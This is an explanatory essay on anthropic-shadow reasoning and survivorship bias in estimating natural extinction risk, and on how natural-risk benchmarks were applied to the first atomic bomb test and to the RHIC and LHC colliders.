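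Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives a false sense of security that planet-sterilising events are extremely rare. In their view, this record seems compatible even with an average region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years, if our planet has been extremely lucky.

At that rate, the chance of lasting 4 billion years is e^(−400,000), or about 1 in 10^174,000. They argue that the size of this number makes no difference, because only planets that survived have anyone on them to calculate it. The shorter version in *Nature*, which Thomas quotes, uses an interval of 1,000 years and states the argument's assumption that intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise. If some observers could arise much sooner, a high rate of catastrophe would leave mostly young civilisations,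 and an old one like ours would be surprising.

Tegmark and Bostrom think we can still learn about the risk from evidence on which our existence did not depend, such as planets elsewhere and the date Earth formed. They argue from this evidence that sterilising events are very rare.

It is possible to accept the claim about hazard records but reject the claim about survival time. The anthropic shadow removes only disasters that would have killed everyone from the record, and the bounds based on survival time limit how common those disasters can be.

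Supervolcanoes show how much difference this makes. Suppose that nine in ten super-eruptions would be fatal to humanity, and that the surviving record shows one every 17,000 years. The record would include only the nonfatal tenth, so fatal eruptions would actually occur about every 1,900 years. Humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would then be about 1 in 10^46. Only someone who thinks that humanity's survival time is no evidence about the risk could believe in such a high rate.

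If super-eruptions are ten times as frequent as the older estimate of one every 1.1 million years, the same lethality gives a fatal eruption every 122,000 years. Humanity would then have had about a one in five chance of lasting this long, so a tenfold correction would be compatible with the survival record. A large anthropic shadow is therefore most plausible for hazards that are rare to begin with.

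Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the claim about survival time as a possible objection to their bounds. They modelled it and concluded that it probably makes little difference. If either claim is right and nobody corrects for it, the natural rate will look lower than it is, and a limit on AI risk set at that apparent rate would be stricter than its supporters intended.

### What the papers left unmeasured

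Ćirković and colleagues conclude that risk analysts should correct for the anthropic shadow when predicting future events from past ones, and should be more cautious about both natural and human-made risks. They apply this to a 1983 argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders are safe because Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic natural collisions. If the feared accident would destroy everything, any observer would find that Earth had survived, so Ćirković and colleagues say its survival should provide no comfort.

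For asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, the paper says that the bias pushes estimates down but gives no corrected frequencies. Ćirković's 2008 essay warns of underestimates with "possibly tragic consequences", but it includes no figures either.

In his 2007 paper he was more agnostic, concluding that we can't tell from Earth's own past whether it has had more or fewer catastrophes than a typical planet, and that astronomers would have to look elsewhere. He suggested, for example, the nearby star Tau Ceti, where a 2004 study of the surrounding dust implied about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material as in the solar system. Any Earth-like planet there would presumably face heavier bombardment than ours, which is evidence about the range of possible conditions that we can't get from craters on Earth.

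Ćirković and colleagues say that a real correction would require further work to establish the shape of the boundary between survivable and unsurvivable events, how the chance of survival has changed over time and how different hazards combine. The hazards may also have become more or less frequent. Biologists still disagree about how even the impact 66 million years ago affected the course of evolution, so it is hard to say which other impacts would have prevented humans from evolving. In their 2010 paper, Ćirković and colleagues promised to simulate many planets in a later study.

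The most important missing number is Q, which is 1 minus the lethality of a hazard that humans have faced. For 10 km asteroids during human history, the correction is at most a factor of 1.1 if the lethality is 10%, and at most a factor of 10 if it is 90%.

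## How large the survivorship distortion is

Without a value for Q, we can't tell how biased the record of eruptions and impacts is. Humanity's survival time is easier to test for the same bias, because that requires only an assumption about when planets or species produce observers. Two teams have tried this, and both found that the corrected data still put useful limits on the risk. Thomas later argued that there was no bias to correct.

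### The Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom first considered other planets, because life on Earth could have survived the destruction of one. If a planet had turned into a black hole, its gravity would still pull on its neighbours, and astronomers would have noticed an unseen mass. They have found none in the solar system, whose planets have lasted 4.6 billion years. The same reasoning applies to strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter on contact. However, a collapsing planet might throw out particles that go on to destroy the Earth, leaving no one to observe the collapse. Old stars are evidence against this possibility. A star would capture such particles more easily than a planet would, yet many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

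This test does not work for vacuum decay. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so we would see it destroy other worlds only when it destroyed us. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Suppose vacuum decay reaches any given place once every τ years on average. A place is still intact t years after the Big Bang with probability e^(−t/τ). If a planet forms at time a and takes another b years to produce observers, its region lasts long enough with probability e^(−(a+b)/τ), which is e^(−a/τ) × e^(−b/τ). The second factor doesn't depend on when the planet formed, so it cancels when we compare early planets with late ones. This helps because nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve.

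Planets that form late are still less likely to escape. If τ is 1 billion years, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang is 60 times as likely to escape as one that formed when the Earth did, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom took the formation dates of habitable planets from a published simulation and calculated, for different values of τ, the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as ours. The chance is less than 5% if τ is below 2.5 billion years, less than 1% if it is below 1.6 billion, and less than 0.1% if it is below 1.1 billion. Their headline limit of about one catastrophe per billion years comes from the 0.1% threshold. They expect that a more detailed calculation would change the limit only by a small factor.

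The penalty makes sense only if a disaster that strikes before a planet forms also stops the planet from forming. Vacuum decay would do that. A black hole that swallowed one planet would not prevent others from forming later, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about how often that happens. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* calls this use of the date a fundamental error, arguing that the assumption is false for most of the disasters Tegmark and Bostrom discuss. In the extended version of their paper, they use the formation date only for vacuum decay, where the assumption holds.

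Their limit of one in a billion a year also applies only to events that humans do not cause and that permanently sterilise a planet. It does not cover a super-eruption or a new disease that killed every human but left other species alive. It therefore excludes supervolcanoes, which account for almost all of Ord's estimate of natural risk.

### Four models of when observers arrive

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked for the bias in the record of our own species. They define observerhood as the ability to collect and analyse reliable data on one's own survival record, for example by dating fossils. Species that die out before this stage never estimate their own extinction rate. They therefore asked how probable a 200,000-year record is, at a given extinction rate, among species that reach observerhood rather than among all species. The answer depends on when species tend to reach observerhood,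 and they tried four possibilities.

In the simplest model, observerhood arrives by chance in a single step, with the same probability θ each year. A mutation that made complex language possible would be an example. If the extinction rate is μ, the likelihood of a t-year record becomes:

((θ + μ)/θ) e^(−μt) − (μ/θ) e^(−(μ+θ)t)

If the step usually comes quickly, this is almost the same as the original e^(−μt). The bias is worst when the step is so slow that hardly any species would live to reach it. To find out how bad it can get, take out the common factor e^(−μt):

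e^(−μt) × [1 + μ(1 − e^(−θt))/θ]

As θ shrinks towards zero, (1 − e^(−θt))/θ approaches t, and the likelihood approaches:

(1 + μt) e^(−μt)

The correction therefore multiplies the original likelihood by at most 1 + μt, however slowly observers arise. At an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, μt is 2.3, so the likelihood rises from 0.1 to at most 0.33. Lowering it to 0.1 again requires a μt of 3.9, which raises the bound from 1.2 to 1.9 extinctions per 100,000 years. The table gives the paper's bounds in the same unit.

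| Average time to observerhood | Bound at L = 0.1 | Bound at L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| 20,000 years | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 200,000 years | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.9 | 8.3 |

(The paper prints values of θ for the two middle rows that correspond to 5,000 and 50,000 years, but its bounds fit the times given here.)

The bias is limited because species that become observers despite a high extinction rate must do so quickly. If species typically died out after 1,000 years but typically needed a million years to become observers, only about one in a thousand would succeed. Those would take about 1,000 years on average, because almost none would last much longer. A species that finds 200,000 years in its past can therefore still conclude that its extinction rate was not that high.

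If fatal disasters strike at random at rate μ, then (1 + μt)e^(−μt) is also the chance that no more than one strikes in t years. Correcting for the bias is therefore like allowing for one fatal disaster. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, we would expect about 14 of them in 200,000 years, so allowing for one makes little difference.

The next two models make early observers rarer. In the first, the chance of the step grows over time, as it might if larger populations invent more. In the second, several steps must happen in order, such as advances in tools, culture and language. If the steps are slow enough, both models lead to the same rule, which allows for k extinctions instead of one. In the first model, k measures how steeply the chance grows, and in the second it is the number of steps.

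A large enough k could therefore make the record worthless as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how large k must be for a 200,000-year record to be typical if the extinction rate equals their loosest bound, 1 in 14,000 a year. In the growing-chance model, k must be 14. Observers then have less than a one in a trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years of the species' origin, and about a 1% chance of appearing within 100,000 years. The model with several steps needs a similar k. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it unrealistic to be so confident that observers would appear late.

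### Observers on a fixed timetable

In the last model, observerhood always takes a fixed number of years, f, so the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − f)). Only the years after the first f count as evidence, as with the species that always needed 200,000 years before it could date fossils.

If f is 190,000 years, our species' record provides 10,000 years of evidence, and the bound at L = 0.1 loosens from 1 in 87,000 a year to 1 in 4,300. If f extends to when people learned to date fossils, we have roughly a century of evidence, and the bound is about 1 in 43. If f extends to today, the record contains no information about the extinction rate.

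Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because almost every biological and cultural process involves some chance. In their example, the extinction rate is 1 in 10,000 a year and humans need exactly 200,000 years to become observers. They put the chance of surviving that long at 1 in 200 million, and ask why something so improbable could happen but science could not arrive unusually early.

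The formula gives e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. The paper's figure is closer to e^(−19), or 1 in 178 million, which is the chance that a species already 10,000 years old will last another 190,000. This figure suits the paper's argument better, because if a species has even a 1 in 178 million chance of producing observers in its first 10,000 years, early observers will be as common as late ones at this extinction rate, and long records like ours will no longer be typical. To assume a fixed timetable, someone must therefore be more than 99.999999% sure that science could not have developed early.

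They also offer some evidence that the timing varied. Symbolic art and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of artwork and advanced tools in Africa date back as far as 164,000 years. Some groups were therefore more than 100,000 years ahead of others, which is half the age of the species by the Ethiopian dates.

This is weaker evidence about the later steps. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within about the past 12,000 years, after at least 180,000 years without it. That looks more like a response to some shared condition than separate accidents, so a timetable with a late start and little room for variation may be less absurd than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest. But their argument only needs the chance of early science to be better than about one in a hundred million.

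### The argument that there is no bias

Thomas thinks both teams corrected for something that needs no correction. He starts from the premise that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether we could have had different evidence. Humans could never have found that an eruption had wiped them out, but they still know that none did, and this is evidence that such eruptions are rare.

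He accepts the arithmetic of the toy model, in which half of all periods have an eruption, nine in ten eruptions are fatal, and survivors find an eruption in only one period in 11. But he objects to using it to infer the true eruption rate from a survivor's record. A species that looks back over 11 periods and finds one eruption could conclude that eruptions happen in half of all periods, as the correction factor of 5.5 implies, or in one period in 11, the rate in its record. The table applies his reasoning to both possibilities.

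| | If eruptions happen in half of all periods | If they happen in one period in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no eruption is fatal in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, if none is fatal | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row contains the bias that Ćirković and colleagues described, which favours frequent eruptions by about four to one. The correction leaves out the first row, which favours rare eruptions by 280 to one because frequent eruptions would almost certainly have killed everyone by now. Together, the two rows favour rare eruptions by 72 to one.

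The ratio is exactly the same for a coin that lands heads once in 11 flips, if the choice is between a fair coin and one with a 1 in 11 chance of heads. The survivors can therefore take the observed frequency at face value, as they would with the coin. Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect, which is also the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without asking how common the disease is.

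Thomas makes the same criticism of the four models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became observers, then asked what our long survival adds as evidence. But becoming observers is also evidence about the extinction rate, because fewer species get that far when the rate is high. Our full evidence is that humanity both lasted 200,000 years and became observers within that time. The probability of this is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a surviving species becomes observers within t years. That chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it doesn't affect the comparison between rates, and we get the original bounds back.

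The clearest case is a fixed timetable. If observerhood takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that reaches it has a record of the same length, so that length can't distinguish between extinction rates. But a species has a 10% chance of reaching observerhood at an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year and a 99.8% chance at 1 in 100 million. These are the same probabilities that made our 200,000-year record look like evidence for a low rate.

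The correction also tightens the limit on vacuum decay. Counting the full 13.7 billion years our region of space has lasted, as Thomas does, moves the 95% limit from one event per 2.5 billion years to one per 4.5 billion.

To show that our own existence makes no difference to the estimate, he imagines Jill, a Martian who faces no danger from eruptions on Earth and so could have found that one had wiped out humans. She learns that humans have survived, along with everything else that a human called Jack knows about Earth's history. Jack knows only one thing that she doesn't, which is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill should estimate the eruption rate from the record as it stands, Jack should too.

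The example is persuasive, but it depends on how Jill came to be studying Earth. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has ever had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would have found such centenarians even if it weren't. If he had picked ten people when they were young and all of them had reached 100, it would be excellent evidence. Jill would be like the researcher who sought out centenarians if she had searched the galaxy for a planet with living scientists, and like the one who picked young people if she had watched Earth from the beginning. Thomas thinks humans are more like the second case in the respect that matters, but the analogy alone isn't enough to settle the question.

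### Bets that go wrong

Writers on internet forums have argued against the anthropic shadow by asking what it would lead people to do. Suppose Carol has to cross a ravine twice and can use either of two identical-looking bridges. One collapses under 99 walkers in 100, the other under one in 100. She picks one at random and gets across. If her survival is no evidence of which bridge she took, because she could never have observed her own death, she should have no preference between them for the return trip and would switch for a penny.

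Carol's chance of surviving both crossings is about 1% if she plans to switch bridges and 49% if she plans to stay with the same one. So before setting out, she would plan to stay. Reasoning from the shadow would then lead her to abandon a good plan halfway through.

Forecasts have the same problem. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land tails every time, and heads kills the forecaster. After seven tails, ordinary updating puts the chance that the next flip is heads at 1 in 258. Someone who thinks survival is uninformative still puts it at 1 in 4. If each forecaster has a friend who is paid for the forecaster's accuracy, whether or not the forecaster lives, the second forecaster's friend should expect less money.

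These examples refute a crude version of the shadow, in which surviving a danger is never evidence about it. They are less decisive about the prehistoric record, because Carol existed before the first crossing and could make a plan, but no human scientist existed 200,000 years ago to make plans for the species. To apply the argument to us, we need a rule about what to expect before taking our own existence into account.

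### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers have proposed two main rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, as Simpson defines it, they should reason as if they were drawn at random from all possible observers, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Self-indication therefore favours scenarios with more people.

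Suppose a coin flip decides whether one person will exist (heads) or ten (tails). Someone in this world who doesn't know the result should give tails a probability of 1/2 under self-sampling and 10/11 under self-indication.

Suppose that a billion people live on a planet in an early era, and that another billion live there in a later era if the species survives a danger in between. The danger kills everyone with a probability of either 90% or 10%, and the two seemed equally plausible at the start. The table shows what someone in the later era should believe about the danger's probability under each rule.

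| Rule | Number of planets like this | Reference class | Probability that the danger was the 90% kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | Any | Not needed | 10% |
| Self-indication | Any | Not needed | 10% |
| Self-sampling | One | Everyone | 10% |
| Self-sampling | Very many | Everyone | 16% |
| Self-sampling | Very many | People in the later era only | 50% |

On a single planet, the two rules agree with each other and with ordinary updating. If the danger is 90%, the later era exists one time in ten and, when it does, contains half the people. Under self-sampling, a person then has a 5% chance of being in the later era. If the danger is 10%, the chance is 45%. Being in the later era therefore favors the lower danger by nine to one, the same odds that ordinary updating gives a survivor.

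The answers differ when there are many planets. Some species will then survive even the worse danger, so there will be people in the later era either way. If the reference class is everyone, 9% of people live in the later era under the worse danger and 47% under the milder one, so being in the later era is still evidence for the milder one. Only the last row, where the class contains only people in the later era, gives the full anthropic shadow, because everyone in that class has survived and survival is therefore no evidence.

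The models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are closely related to that row. Suppose we pick a random observer from all those who can date fossils, across a very large number of planets. If populations stay constant, the chance that the observer's species is at least 200,000 years old exactly equals the models' corrected likelihood. Their correction is therefore right for someone who accepts self-sampling, many planets and that reference class, while Thomas's result is right for someone who accepts self-indication.

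Thomas thinks, without relying on self-indication, that people who know who and where they are should match their beliefs to the known chances. They should give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads however many lives depend on it. He thinks the question of what someone should believe before knowing even that they are a person is too strange to guide ordinary reasoning about risk. He accepts that philosophers who work on the subject dispute this.

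*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) offers some support for doing without a narrow reference class. It describes a method in which people condition on all the evidence they have, while allowing that the evidence could have been different. Under this method, the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough. The paper is about life elsewhere in the universe and doesn't directly test the shadow. But the full shadow requires a small class, and the paper's result doesn't cover small classes.

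### The best case for the shadow

Believers in the anthropic shadow can appeal to the size of the universe. We don't infer from Earth's liquid water that most planets have it. With so many planets, some were bound to have water, and living things will find themselves on those. In the same way, if enough planets have life, some species will last 200,000 years even at a high extinction rate, and only those species will have scientists to date their fossils. On this view, the existence of scientists whose species has a long record is no more surprising at a high rate than at a low one.

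A supporter of self-indication would reply that a low extinction rate produces many more such scientists, so being one of them is evidence for a low rate. But if an astronomer finds two theories of the universe equally plausible, and one predicts a trillion times as many people as the other, self-indication makes her almost certain of the one that predicts more people before she has made any observations. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. If they choose self-sampling instead, they need a reference class, and restricting it to those who can work out the age of their species is defensible, since nobody else can ask the question.

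This defence is coherent, and none of the arguments against the shadow quite refutes it. But it doesn't show that survival time is worthless as evidence. For that, observers must also appear on a nearly fixed timetable. Otherwise a high extinction rate would produce mostly observers with short survival records, and our long record would be evidence against such a rate. The full shadow therefore needs a very large number of inhabited planets, a rule other than self-indication, a narrow reference class and, least plausibly, a rigid timetable.

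### How much of the bound is left

The table gives the bounds that 200,000 years of human survival implies under each view. The rows for several steps come from the forgiveness rule, on the assumption that every step is extremely slow.

| View | Bound at L = 0.1 | Bound at L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No bias (Thomas, or self-indication) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| One chance step to observerhood | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
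| Three chance steps | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 9,400 |
| Fourteen chance steps | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Fixed timetable of 190,000 years | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| Fixed timetable that ends today | No bound | No bound |

Allowing for a few chance steps weakens the modest bound by at most a factor of three and the near-certain one by less than a factor of two. That is smaller than the uncertainty over whether to count from the origin of our species or of our genus. If Thomas is right, and his case is the better one, the bounds do not weaken at all.

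The last row is hard to reconcile with the record of extinct hominins, which the shadow barely affects. On the corrected dates, those species lasted about a million years on average, but a species with an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would have a chance of only about 1 in 10^43 of lasting that long. Anyone who accepts the full shadow would have to hold that *Homo sapiens* faced natural dangers a hundred times worse than its closest relatives did, although they lived on the same continents, were exposed to the same volcanoes and had similar bodies.

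## How natural risk has been used to judge other technologies

Even with a sound upper bound on the natural extinction rate, people still have to decide how much extra risk to accept from technology. Scientists and officials faced that decision before AI, when they tested the first atomic bomb, switched on particle colliders and licensed nuclear plants. Some used natural events as evidence of how dangerous a technology was, while others used natural risk as a standard for how much danger to tolerate. Natural events can be good evidence of a technology's danger even where natural risk is a poor standard for what to tolerate.

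### Compton's limit for the atomic bomb

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, explained the fear to Horgan. Two nitrogen nuclei might fuse into carbon and oxygen, releasing energy that could heat more nitrogen and keep the reaction going. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton.

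Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. Three scientists, including Teller, later wrote a fuller analysis, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They found that air loses energy as radiation faster than fusion can supply it, however hot the air becomes, so the reaction would die out.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) gives the same figure as Horgan and also describes the "Compton constant" that Max Tegmark has proposed for AI.

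The figure probably did not come from a calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), a paper on experiments that might destroy the world, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent reported finding no probability in the Los Alamos analysis, or any basis for deriving one. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". In 1976, Bethe had instead written that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton never corrected Buck's article, which made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life.

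Bethe's public statements became firmer over the years. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) described the public's concern as "very well taken". By 1976 he was saying that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities.

Compton's limit of three in a million was for a single project, so it can't be compared directly with a yearly rate. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in a million a year, humanity runs that much risk every three years. At the rate of 1 in a billion that some people assign to large asteroids, it takes 3,000 years. But Compton seems to have been weighing the risk against losing the war, not against natural risk. Buck quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk of three in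 a million amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

A limit that strict also requires great confidence in the physics. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and that the scientists had reasons to want a reassuring answer. He compares these calculations with those for the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test. Los Alamos expected the bomb to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

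Suppose there was a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the ignition analysis, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition if there was one. These illustrative figures give a total risk of 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit.

### Cosmic rays as evidence about colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A letter to Scientific American asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned that the collider might conceivably produce strangelets, small lumps of strange matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that his reply, which was meant to reassure, seems to have started a new fear about strangelets.

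Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the dangers of its collider, RHIC. Their revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet, a tiny lump of strange matter, to consume the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable, and strangelets would have to last long enough to be dangerous. The collider would have to be able to make them. They would also need a negative charge, because a positive strangelet would repel other nuclei and sit harmlessly inside a cloud of electrons. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely to hold and considered the theoretical case against the disaster sufficient on its own.

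The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. If any of these collisions could trigger vacuum decay, a natural one would almost certainly have done so already, so the reviewers put the chance that RHIC would do it below 2 × 10^−36.

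For strangelets, they used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its iron-rich surface from cosmic rays. The calculation has four steps:

- About 10^28 suitable collisions between iron nuclei have happened on the Moon in 5 billion years.
- A strangelet made there would usually be moving so fast that it would break up before it came to rest. The reviewers assumed that one in a million would survive, which leaves 10^22 collisions that count.
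- The Moon has not turned into strange matter, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is probably below 1 in 10^22 per collision.
- Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions gives a risk below 2 × 10^−11, or 1 in 50 billion, over ten years.

This result assumes that iron collisions produce strangelets about as readily as gold collisions, and that collisions at lower energies than RHIC's are at least as dangerous. If only gold collisions at RHIC's energy count, the Moon has had about as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce, so its survival sets no limit on the risk.

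The Moon argument has another weakness. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive, whereas debris from a cosmic ray that hits the Moon flies onward at nearly the speed of light. If collisions produce strangelets only at low speed relative to the centre of mass, none made on the Moon would survive. To avoid this problem, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked at the rare cases in which two cosmic rays of similar energy collide head-on in space.

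Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in interstellar gas and end up inside new stars. If p is the chance that one collision makes such a strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10^16 × p of them. Each contaminated star would eventually explode in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had caused half of them, so p must be below 10^−19. That limits the risk from RHIC to 2 × 10^−8, or 1 in 50 million, over ten years. If strangelets took much longer to consume a star, the limit would be a hundred times higher.

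The table lists the limits with two conversions. The last column multiplies each ten-year limit by 6 billion, the world population at the time.

| Evidence | Nuclei and energy assumed | Limit over ten years | Limit per year | Average deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon | Gold, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | 12,000 |
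| Moon | Iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 60,000 |
| Moon | Gold, RHIC energy | None | None | None |
| Supernovae | Gold or lead, RHIC energy | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million | 120 |

All of these are upper bounds, and Kent stresses that they are consistent with a true risk of zero. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the supernova limit does not rule out danger from strangelets that last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than millions of years. These would decay harmlessly in space but could survive long enough in a laboratory to start absorbing matter. They conclude that no limit from observation alone is fully satisfactory if critics may assume the worst at every step.

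### What the bounds allowed

The physicists at first made their limits sound more reassuring than they were. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at their limit of 1 in 500 million a year, the chance of producing at least one dangerous strangelet in that time would be 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review had lunar limits ten times looser than those in the table, and described a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized this, the reviewers removed the phrase and said they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable.

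The lunar limits are also weaker than they look. Each limit is the risk at which the Moon would have produced one dangerous strangelet on average, which still leaves a 37% chance that it survived. In the terms used for human survival, this is a relative likelihood of 0.37, a lower standard of proof than the 0.1 used for the "modest confidence" bounds. Requiring 0.1 would raise every lunar limit by a factor of 2.3.

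To avoid the survivorship problem, Tegmark and Bostrom extended their own limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years to colliders. They relied on the Brookhaven review's claim that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of at most 1 in a trillion a year. Because 1,000 is a minimum, the true limit could be much lower.

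CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, relied on similar evidence for its larger collider, the LHC. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concludes that the survival of astronomical bodies rules out black holes that would grow fast enough to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. It also reports that data from RHIC strengthened the case against strangelets. Theory alone has been less dependable. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's assurance that accelerators could not make black holes.

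### The asteroid test

None of this evidence settles how small a risk must be to be acceptable. Officials considered one answer, which Kent calls the argument of dominant risk. In its simplest form, it holds that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces. A narrower form counts only natural risks that people can't currently avoid. Either form can also require the new risk to be very small by comparison.

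Kent takes large asteroids as the greatest natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well. He assumes one 10 km impact every 100 million years. If every such impact killed everyone, the extinction risk would be 10^−8 a year, and allowing for doubt that everyone would die might lower it to 10^−9. The resulting asteroid test accepts an artificial extinction risk below about 10^−9 a year, or far below it in the stricter version. Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed the test as a possible justification for the collider limits, including in a Brookhaven memo of February 2000.

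Whether RHIC passes the test depends on which limit and which asteroid figure are used. It passes easily under the lunar limit for iron at lower energy, but fails by factors of 200 and 1,000 under the other lunar limits. Under the supernova limit of 1 in 500 million a year, it fails by a factor of two if the asteroid risk is 1 in a billion, and passes if the risk is 1 in 100 million.

The choice of hazard matters even more. If the officials had used Ord's later estimate of 1 in a million a year for all natural risks as the benchmark, the supernova limit would have been 500 times below it. Supervolcanoes account for most of the difference.

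Kent reports that many thoughtful people find some form of the argument that a risk is tolerable if it is small next to natural risk reasonable, and that equally many find it irrational. He sides with the second group, mainly because one danger is no reason to add another that people could avoid. Everyone alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years if nothing else kills them first, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had not agreed to the risk would get little sympathy for arguing that this was small next to natural deaths.

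He also objects that people could avoid the asteroid risk by finding and deflecting asteroids. The objection is weaker for the asteroids that the test relies on, which are too large for any known method of deflection. But it still has some merit, because surveys have found most large asteroids, so an allowance based on the long-run average risk is higher than the risk people face now.

Another problem is that the test judges each technology separately. If a hundred projects each carried a risk just under 1 in a billion a year, all of them would pass, but together they would be up to a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids.

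Kent's main objection applies to treating a risk below the natural rate as sufficient reason to go ahead, but not to using the natural rate as a ceiling. Under a ceiling, a project that exceeds the natural rate is rejected, and a project below it still needs to be justified.

### Kent's alternative limits

Kent proposes judging a catastrophe risk by its expected number of deaths. If the catastrophe has probability p and would kill all N people alive, that number is p × N. With N at 6 billion, it falls below one only if p is below 1.6 × 10^−10, or about 1 in 6 billion. He argues that the probability must be well below this for the risk to count as negligible.

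The argument is that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. Societies are generally averse to risk, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers profit on average. The death of everyone is also at least as bad, per person, as a single death. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people is therefore at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120. Only one of the limits in the table, the 1 in 50 billion from the Moon, is below Kent's threshold, and only by a factor of eight.

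De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The risk looks trivial for any one person, since 1 in 50 million is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But unlike a shark attack, the strangelet would kill everyone at once. Those who reject the multiplication need to explain why a chance of killing everyone should count for less than the expected number of deaths.

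A stricter limit comes from rules on nuclear waste. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board required that the yearly risk of serious harm from a solid waste site stay below 1 in 100,000 for the people most exposed, and that operators keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. A typical accident at such a site might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to a disaster that killed a billion times as many would limit its probability to about a billion times less, or 10^−15 a year. Kent thinks the limit should be well below that, because of risk aversion.

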